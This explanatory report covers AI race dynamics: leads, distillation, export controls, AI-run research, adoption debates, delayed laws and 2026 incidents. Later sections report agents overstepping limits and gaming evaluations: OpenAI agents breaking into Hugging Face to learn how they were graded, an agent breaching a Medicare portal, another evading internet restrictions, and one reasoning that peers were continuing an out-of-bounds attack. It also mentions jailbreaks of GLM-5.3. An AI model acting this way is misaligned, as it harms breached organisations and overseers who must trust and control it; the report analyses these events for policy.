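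Speed mattered as well. Cortés and Pizarro each took an imperial capital within about two years, before their opponents could learn to fight them, while the Mapuche had longer to learn. The United States had four years to build up its nuclear arsenal, but made only about fifty bombs in the first three.

The successful leaders also used their advantage to gain control that would outlast it. The Spaniards took land, silver mines and the existing systems of tax and labour, so it no longer mattered much whether a Mexican farmer could get a steel sword. Britain's factories didn't give it a similar hold over Germany or America. The successful leaders also had help from epidemics or from local people who hated the existing rulers more than they feared the newcomers.

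Finally, the Spanish and Portuguese wanted to conquer. Truman didn't, and Edward VII rejected the idea. It is hard to say how reassuring this is, because religion and law constrained the rulers of Spain and Portugal at least as much as they constrained later governments, and those rulers still found justifications for conquest.

These conditions fit the cases, but writers hand-picked famous cases, and it is easy to find a pattern with five cases and five conditions.

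The sample is also too small to rule much out. If a quarter of leads like these ended in world domination, there would still be about a 24% chance of finding none in five cases, even with random sampling. The cases are good evidence that domination isn't the normal result of a technological lead, but they can't show that it is rare.

AI also differs from the bomb in ways that could help either the leader or its followers. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies are developing AI fairly openly and that it is already useful all over the world, which should make it spread faster. But extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating, so a follower in 1949 needed only a modest arsenal to end the leader's advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop adding to a country's power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing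 to AGI*, note that losing a race is much less frightening if the losers can still catch up afterwards. The Soviet Union was able to catch up because the United States left it alone for four years.

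## How long do leads in AI last?

The best AI model usually holds the lead for about seven weeks, whereas the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, combines more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and records which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026, each for less than a hundred days.

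Companies hold the lead for longer than their models do, because a company's new model often overtakes its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98. In Epoch's table of scores, OpenAI had the top model from 11 December 2025 until the data end in June 2026. But the margin was sometimes tiny. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.0, and each score could be off by several points. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, so some of the 17 changes may not have been real.

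National leads have lasted longest. Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of its index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have been 7 months behind on average, with a gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of lead time compare closed models with open-weight ones. A model's weights are the numbers its developer sets by training it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so its developer can't withdraw it later or control who uses it.

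Researchers usually take an open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored as well, and count the time between the two. Epoch AI does this with its general index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does it with Epoch's index of hacking ability. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), both government bodies, run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covered two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The newest figure is from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

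| Source | Date | What it compared with the closed frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open models, general ability | 3 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
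| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |

These figures don't show a clear trend. The gap AISI measures was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and then narrowed, while the general gap Epoch measures grew slightly.

The lag depends heavily on the test. On AISI's short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as a closed model released five months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. Axios' headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was premature. The article reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that people see). A week later, the British and American testers found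 it far behind the best American models at hacking.

A follower's lag also grows every day until its next release. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Measuring lags only on release days makes followers look closer than they usually are.

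scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out a more serious problem. The published figures look backwards, counting the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Arguments about dominance depend on how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. These are the same only if both improve at the same speed. Suppose the leader has 100 points and gains 10 a month, while the follower has 70 and gains 5. The leader passed 70 three months ago, but the follower won't reach 100 for another six months. On Raschka's scale, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points on 3 December and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. Nobody knows yet when an open model will reach 368.

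A company that is months behind can still make a lead less profitable by selling the leader's earlier level of ability cheaply. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks that both models solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. A company with a lead of a few months has to earn back its research costs before customers decide that the earlier level is good enough.

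### An attack in 32 steps

In one of AISI's tests, a second developer matched the first within a month. The test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about twenty machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to carry out a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. Anthropic had kept the model from the public and given it to selected defenders first. By the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the attack too.

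OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Training a large model usually takes months, so OpenAI almost certainly didn't reach a similar ability by copying Mythos Preview. The two companies probably got their results separately, much as Whittle and von Ohain did with the jet engine.

However, the few weeks between the two results are the time between AISI's tests, and AISI can test a model only once a company provides it. Anthropic may have had its model for months before providing it, and OpenAI may have had its own for just as long or longer.

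Two models can both finish the attack without being equally good at it. AISI gives each model ten attempts on this network. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 35% chance of failing all ten, so luck can affect which model finishes first. By July, four closed models had finished the attack, and the best two had succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts, according to UK AISI / CAISI. Kimi K3 finished once and reached step 17 on average.

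The same assessment included a second test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The strongest models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Moonshot appears three months behind Anthropic if we look only at who had finished The Last Ones, but the other results suggest a longer lag. The simulated network also has no defenders, so these results don't show how long a lead lasts against a well-protected company.

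By September, Anthropic's researchers thought that others had caught up. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Using simple techniques, the researchers could get around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a competing product and gains if customers distrust open models. But Barry's estimate of six to seven months for the same model is close to this five-month gap, and Fasano and colleagues claimed only that GLM-5.3's abilities were similar in kind, not equally good.

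### How followers catch up

Chinese developers have stayed this close with far less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Followers catch up partly because they learn from what leaders publish, even if it is only the news that something works. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The bombing of Hiroshima likewise showed Soviet scientists that an atomic bomb could work. But a follower still has to work out the details and then train a model, and the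 leader keeps improving in the meantime.

Researchers who leave a leading lab for a follower take knowledge with them. But researchers also move the other way, and the leaders can pay more, which limits how much followers gain. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with roughly $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Distillation favours followers more clearly, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. The follower sends the leader's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. It doesn't need the leader's weights or code. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude.

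Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) can be enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have been able to collect 100 billion from Claude. How well distillation works depends on the size of the model that is learning. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. A model with 32 billion parameters that learned from R1's answers scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than in general use. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for some, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

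People disagree about how much the latest Chinese models owe to distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* says distillation is widely believed to be behind their rapid progress, although several Chinese companies deny this. The newsletter Interconnects argued that it contributed little to Kimi K3 and credited Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in the autumn of 2026, which should help settle the question. If the defences work and Chinese models still keep up, distillation probably wasn't essential.

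The fastest way to catch up would be to steal a leading model's weights. The weights are stored in a large file, and a thief who copies it has the model without having to train it. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

Stealing an AI model ends its developer's lead only for that model. The thief needs enough chips to run it and doesn't get the staff or the experiments behind the next one, so at the current pace of AI progress the stolen model would be out of date within months. A stolen model would be far more valuable if it could do AI research by itself, because the thief could use it to develop its successor.

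### What could keep followers behind

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the effect is hard to see in the figures on how far China lags. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that the gap in computing power hadn't changed much over time, and thought this was why the gap in ability hadn't either. Chinese companies can get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them in other countries. But China might have caught up by now without the controls, so the steady gap doesn't show that they failed. Epoch thought that the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the following two or three years, and that American data centres then under construction could widen it. In the longer run, China may make enough good chips of its own.

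The American government later tightened its rules on data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had delayed releases because it had less access to chips. It forecasts that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind if defences against distillation also hold them back, but Raschka measured a lag of only about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap looks larger on Artificial Analysis's main index, where Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its methods and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, which may account for part of that gap.

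Chips and money aren't enough by themselves. Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world and American export controls don't limit its chip supply, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it came out on 1 December 2026. Moonshot's latest model had been 64 days behind at its own release. (Amazon may not have put its best work into a model that it gives away.)

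Capital could still become more important as models get more expensive. The leading companies will soon have single data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars. AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments rather than on the final training of a model. Followers such as MiniMax and Zhipu also spend more on experiments than on final training, and they would need far fewer experiments if copying the leaders were enough.

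Leaders can also become more secretive. They already hide much of the reasoning that their models produce before answering, which leaves rivals with less to distil. They could go further and keep their best models for themselves or a few customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A company that does this gives up revenue it may need to pay for its next data centre.

Public rankings can't show how far ahead a company is internally. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it for its own research until July, and then releases it. If a rival releases an equally good model in August, the rankings will show a lead of one month. The first company's actual lead may have been seven months, or one month if the rival also kept its model private for half a year. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. All the lags in the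 table therefore measure the time between releases, which is only a rough guide to when each company first had a given capability.

### Is AI research by AI widening the gap?

Internal models matter most if companies use them to build better ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

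OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports similar figures for the company's own research. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of research tasks that its AI agents could complete on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 35% of tasks launching them. OpenAI says people remain central to the work.

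Both sets of figures are self-reported. A company raising money benefits from looking close to automating its own research, so outsiders should be cautious about the figures until someone independent can check them.

An AI that does a large share of research also speeds it up less than that share might suggest. If Claude did 26% of Anthropic's research instantly and the other 74% took people as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half of the work instantly to double the speed. The real gain is probably smaller, because Claude takes time too and researchers often have to wait for computing power to run experiments. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of speed.

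In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and co-authors judge that the feedback from AI to AI research is still too weak to sustain itself. For example, if better AI makes research 10% faster, the extra research improves AI enough to add another 5%, and each later round adds half as much as the last, the gains level off at a total of 20%. Progress would keep accelerating by itself only if each round produced at least as much as the one before. This matters because, in Sytsma's RAND simulations, nearly all of the extreme gaps between rivals appeared in runs where he assumed self-sustaining feedback.

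Even strong feedback would widen the gap only if the leader benefited more than its followers, who also have AI agents. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth in revenue. A company that uses an agent three months behind the best one probably gets much of the same help.

But it may not be able to afford as much of that help. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, more than a junior researcher's pay. OpenAI pays less than that to run its own models, but a rival with a tenth of the computing power would struggle to match that use. Epoch AI expects this difference in AI help to become important within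 a few years, and thinks it could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

The lags measured so far don't show this. The average lag Epoch measured for open models grew from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, but a change that small could come from the timing of a few releases.

### What a durable lead would look like

The simplest sign that followers are losing ground would be a lag that keeps growing on the same test. It would be clear evidence if Epoch's average lag for open models rose from four months to a year and stayed there through several rounds of releases. For China, a lag well beyond 14 months would be longer than any Epoch has measured since 2023. One long lead wouldn't be enough, since GPT-4 led for almost a year and then lost its place to a model from a much younger company.

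A better, more direct measure of lead time is how long rivals take to match each leading model. Suppose they took three months to match the best model of 2025, six months for the best of 2026, and a year for the best of 2027. That would be strong evidence that leads were becoming durable. It would arrive late, though, because nobody can measure a lead this way until it ends.

A constant lag could also be a warning, because a month's lead represents more progress when AI is advancing faster. If everyone speeds up equally, the lag in months should shrink, as Kokotajlo realised when he corrected his essay. So if a leading company reported a lasting twofold acceleration and its followers stayed four months behind, its advantage would be growing despite the unchanged published lag.

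Measuring how long a lead lasts requires knowing when a company first had a capability, not just when it released it. Outside evaluators could track this by running the same tests on companies' internal models every few months, including those the companies never plan to sell. If the leader's best internal model kept moving further ahead of both its own public models and its rivals' internal ones, its lead would be growing more durable, even if the public rankings still changed every seven weeks.

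## Are institutions keeping up with AI?

When rivals match the best model within months, a law that takes years to write will always be several models behind. This lag would matter much less if AI changed the world slowly, even if the models improved quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect such slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Their essay is probably the strongest current case that institutions will adapt.

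Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", by which they mean that people can stay in control of it, as they did with earlier tools, and that its largest effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean "unimportant". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either.

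### Why adoption is slow

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four steps. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Individual people and firms then adopt the products. Diffusion follows as use spreads, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. Invention can become much faster while the later steps continue at their old pace.

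The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting what the doctor already knew. Hospitals have to find such faults before they can rely on a product, and regulators often require them to look.

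Electricity was slow to raise productivity for a different reason. It barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, and then they had to hire and train people differently. They would have needed to make these changes even with better generators.

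Learning is also slow where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have needed more than two decades because they learn on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor think that these cars also show regulation working. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Regulators did fairly little beyond setting standards, collecting evidence and holding the power to revoke licences.

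This is a good example, but it depends on the cars being on city streets. A regulator has to hear about an accident before it can revoke a licence over it, and when a driverless car hits somebody in San Francisco, there are witnesses and a police report.

The essay also leaves out military AI, which its authors say needs a separate analysis. That is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it means the essay can't rule out most of the ways a first developer might dominate others, since those involve armies or weapons.

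### What the authors of *AI 2027* replied

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its main objection is that they studied the most careful users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. One survey found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, even though hospitals may still lack a good sepsis predictor. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

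Surveys like these count a doctor who asked one question the same as a doctor who asks fifty a day. Still, they point to a gap in the argument that adoption will be slow. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool holds meetings, signs a contract and trains its staff, and somebody can object at each stage. A doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without any of these steps, and the hospital may never know.

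The reply then argues that AI companies, the government and the armed forces matter far more than other users. Half of the government employees in one survey already used AI at least several times a week, and the American defence department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. AI companies are skilled at using AI, face little regulation, and can start using a new model as soon as it works.

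The AI Futures Project also doubts that AI has to learn slowly. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, sometimes with ten or twenty hours of practice. Self-driving cars have taken twenty years, perhaps only because today's AI learns inefficiently, and better AI might not. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become capable enough that evidence about today's systems no longer applies.

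### What the adoption figures show

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of firms, the share saying they use AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, 50% of American firms would be using AI in early 2031.

The census gives a small bakery the same weight as a large bank, so it probably understates how much of the economy uses AI. It also counts a firm as using AI even if it only uses a chatbot to write its newsletter, so it overstates how much work has changed. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly note that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

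Employment looks fairly normal too. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that jobs and wages are still rising even for radiologists, who had seemed easy to replace. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI still can't do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision.

Spending on AI supports the view that institutions are keeping up. The AI Futures Project suggests judging AI by what people pay for it, and Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI #190*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. But a small number of customers could account for that spending even if most firms used no AI.

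So far, the figures support Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy as a whole. They are much weaker evidence about the three users in the reply, since one AI company that automates its own research would hardly move the census figure.

### Harm from models that nobody had adopted

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's risks come mainly from using it rather than developing it, so the speed of invention doesn't directly affect them. But in July 2026, during an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on unreleased models broke into the technology company Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. No hospital or bank had adopted those agents, so caution about adopting AI could not have prevented the attack.

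*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a response published in September 2026, agrees with security experts that OpenAI had failed to take adequate precautions, and argues that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It calls for companies to be liable for what their agents do. It also calls for investment in new methods of control, in turning existing methods into usable tools, and in organisational changes that get staff to use them. It is cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with capability, but only if people fund this work.

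This is a sensible response to the incidents, but it changes the argument. If letting its agents reach the internet counts as OpenAI using them, then the harm still came from use. But a laboratory then starts using a model on the first day of testing, so the decades that other organisations need to adopt it give nobody extra time.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged in an essay that May that attackers can do harm with AI without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt it. They therefore base their hopes about misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society can withstand attacks. For years, defenders have used fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks, to find flaws on a scale that no human could match. Attackers could download them too, but defenders benefited more because they had fuller access to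 their own systems.

The two camps agree on more than the titles of their work suggest. In November 2025 they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, after the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define roughly as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. They also agree that AI would not be a normal technology if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade. At the time, three of the *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

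Their main disagreement is about where such a system could come from. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that progress will need constant feedback from real use. Both seem plausible for different kinds of work. A laboratory can test most code on its own computers overnight, but it can't find out that way whether a drug is safe or an economic policy works. Automated AI research can mostly be tested in the laboratory too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits outside the laboratory to hold even if AI learns to improve itself, but they concede they are more likely to be wrong in that case.

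Both camps also say that rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for it. They want independent auditors to evaluate models during training, protection for whistleblowers, and public reports on safety incidents. Slow adoption outside a laboratory gives governments time to put these measures in place, but they can't learn from it what is happening inside the laboratory.

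### Laws that start after the next few models

Governments have passed laws that cover some of these demands. The table compares how long each law takes to have effect with how far AI might advance in the meantime.

The last column uses the length of tasks that AI can do, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The research organisation METR tracks this length, and Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both estimate that it has recently been doubling about every four months.

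| Law | Became law | Takes effect | Wait | Growth in task length during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months | 8 times |
| Illinois's audit law | July 2026 | 2028 | 18 months | 23 times |
| EU AI Act, enforcement against makers of general-purpose models | August 2024 | August 2026 | 24 months | 64 times |
| EU AI Act, first duties for high-risk uses | August 2024 | December 2027 | 40 months | 1,024 times |

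In Illinois, audits of AI developers start in 2028, eighteen months after the governor signed the law. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in that time. If the best AI could do a task that took a person one working day when the law was signed, the best AI when the audits begin would be able to do one that takes a person about four and a half working weeks.

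These figures assume that the doubling time stays the same, and nobody knows whether it will hold for 18 months, let alone 40. An AI that can work 23 times as long is not 23 times as dangerous. Like the general laws that suffer least from the pacing problem, an audit law stays relevant as AI changes, because an auditor in 2028 will examine whatever models exist then. But the delay means companies can train and use several generations of models before Illinois requires anyone to check them.

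The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from the companies that make these models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

On the same day, companies were due to start meeting stricter requirements for AI in high-risk uses, such as hiring and education. The technical standards they needed weren't ready, and an amending law came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It postponed these duties to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. The first delay, of sixteen months, is long enough for four more doublings. But it may do less harm than a similar delay in supervising the laboratories, because it covers uses where Narayanan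 and Kapoor expect slow adoption anyway.

In the United States, states have acted sooner than Congress. As of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action, even on measures both camps supported. They blame a federal government in which too many people can block a decision. Protecting schools, hospitals and power grids requires legislators to provide funding and agencies to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can order a restriction on AI companies. So they expect governments to keep using emergency powers until ordinary policymaking improves.

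### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages.

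| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieved public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the flaw in the portal | 88 |
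| 19 September | The prime minister's office knew | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answered questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

OpenAI had sent its email at 2.42am to an address where the public can report security problems. The company said the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server. It had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

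OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days before news of the breach reached the Australian prime minister's office. The company took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. The Australian government was also slow. Its cybersecurity staff took a day and a half to open the email, and nine days passed before the country's own AI Safety Institute heard about the breach.

OpenAI might not have found the breach without another incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company was reviewing past training runs because its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach if the company hadn't written, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.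 He also called the attack "not super-sophisticated", which raises doubts about the portal's security.

Institutions can't adapt to a harm until someone notices it. Factory inspectors in the 1830s could inspect a mill in person, but in this case only the company responsible had the records. Before September, even a parliament that could pass a law in a week would not have known there was anything to respond to.

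OpenAI changed its behaviour afterwards. Kwon said it now monitors models in real time during training and sets off an alarm if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. It had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day on searching its records for more. Most of these figures come from OpenAI, but the New South Wales government would know if the claim about its warning were false.

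The Australian government had changed less by December. It had set up a task force, ordered a rapid review and begun considering whether to make companies report such incidents. It plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. The hearing publicly embarrassed OpenAI, and the company said it would welcome mandatory reporting, but nothing yet requires other companies to write within 48 hours.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, which would be a large improvement on 29 days. But the 72 hours start when the company learns of the incident, so the law wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before that. The reports go to New York, and it isn't clear that a breach in which nobody was hurt would be serious enough to report.

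### What defenders did with a head start

The best example of adaptation in 2026 is Project Glasswing, which started before the harm it was meant to prevent. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with strong hacking abilities, to Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and several dozen other organisations that build or maintain important software. They used it to search their own products for flaws. Mozilla, which also had early access, said that a single Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had found.

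This led people to make repairs that protect Firefox's users whichever AI an attacker has. It also showed that repairs were the slow step. When Anthropic announced the programme, it said that maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws its researchers had found with the model. That figure comes from the first weeks and must have improved, but AI can find flaws much faster than volunteers can check a repair.

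The defenders had about five months before Zhipu released an open-weight model with similar kinds of ability. That was enough for a browser maker with its own security team. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies can't find and repair flaws on their own. The Medicare portal break-in fits their point, since it happened two months after the programme began and the agent used an attack that OpenAI itself considered unsophisticated.

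### Pauses and promises

The AI companies also slowed some of their own work. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, an agent got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause for its most capable models, and later that month it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

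These pauses cost the companies money and delayed their work, but they were short. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, a two-week pause leaves a company with AI that can handle tasks about 8% shorter than it otherwise would. The companies decided for themselves when to pause and resume, and in February Anthropic had dropped its earlier promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. A pause is most useful if the company uses it to fix something, as OpenAI seems to have done with its monitoring.

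On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the speed of development within the industry, and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Evaluators inside a company might notice a breach like the Medicare one in days rather than months, but they would need the right to publish what they found.

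So far, the call hasn't visibly slowed the release of new models. By mid-October, Google had released Gemini 4 Argon, with a detailed safety report, and Meta had released Muse Wonder. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the field by early December. Companies could pace themselves without missing a release, for instance by testing each model longer, but outsiders can't yet check whether they do.

Some critics think speed is the wrong target. *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, an October 2026 opinion piece in The Korea Times, blames AI agents' misbehaviour on companies training models to score well on narrow measures, such as how many tasks they complete. It quotes OpenAI's agents reasoning that an attack was out of bounds, but "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A company that trained its models this way at half the speed would get the same behaviour later. The piece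 also questions whose goals companies mean when they talk about aligning AI with human goals, since their leaders' interests differ from those of most workers. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Amodei's position, but they would pace companies through standards for how they organise and supervise their work. A government could check and enforce these standards more easily than a speed limit on research.

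President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI at the White House on 29 September. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. These commitments overlap with what Illinois will require, and could start more than a year sooner. But no court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", and he had recently rejected legal limits on AI. The accord would count as adaptation once an auditor made a company do something it didn't want to do.

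The United States and China went a little further than either had before. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the American government announced that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. Neither country agreed to slow down or to let the other inspect its laboratories. The channel could still help in an emergency, for example if an agent from one country's laboratory broke into the other's power grid and each government had to decide quickly whether it was an attack. But it would help only if the laboratory had already noticed and told its own government, and in June those steps would have taken OpenAI almost three months.

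## What happens when developers believe that the first one wins?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, but by December Anthropic had released another model and again led the field. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. Its directors have a strong reason to refuse if they believe, rightly or wrongly, that the first developer will win everything.

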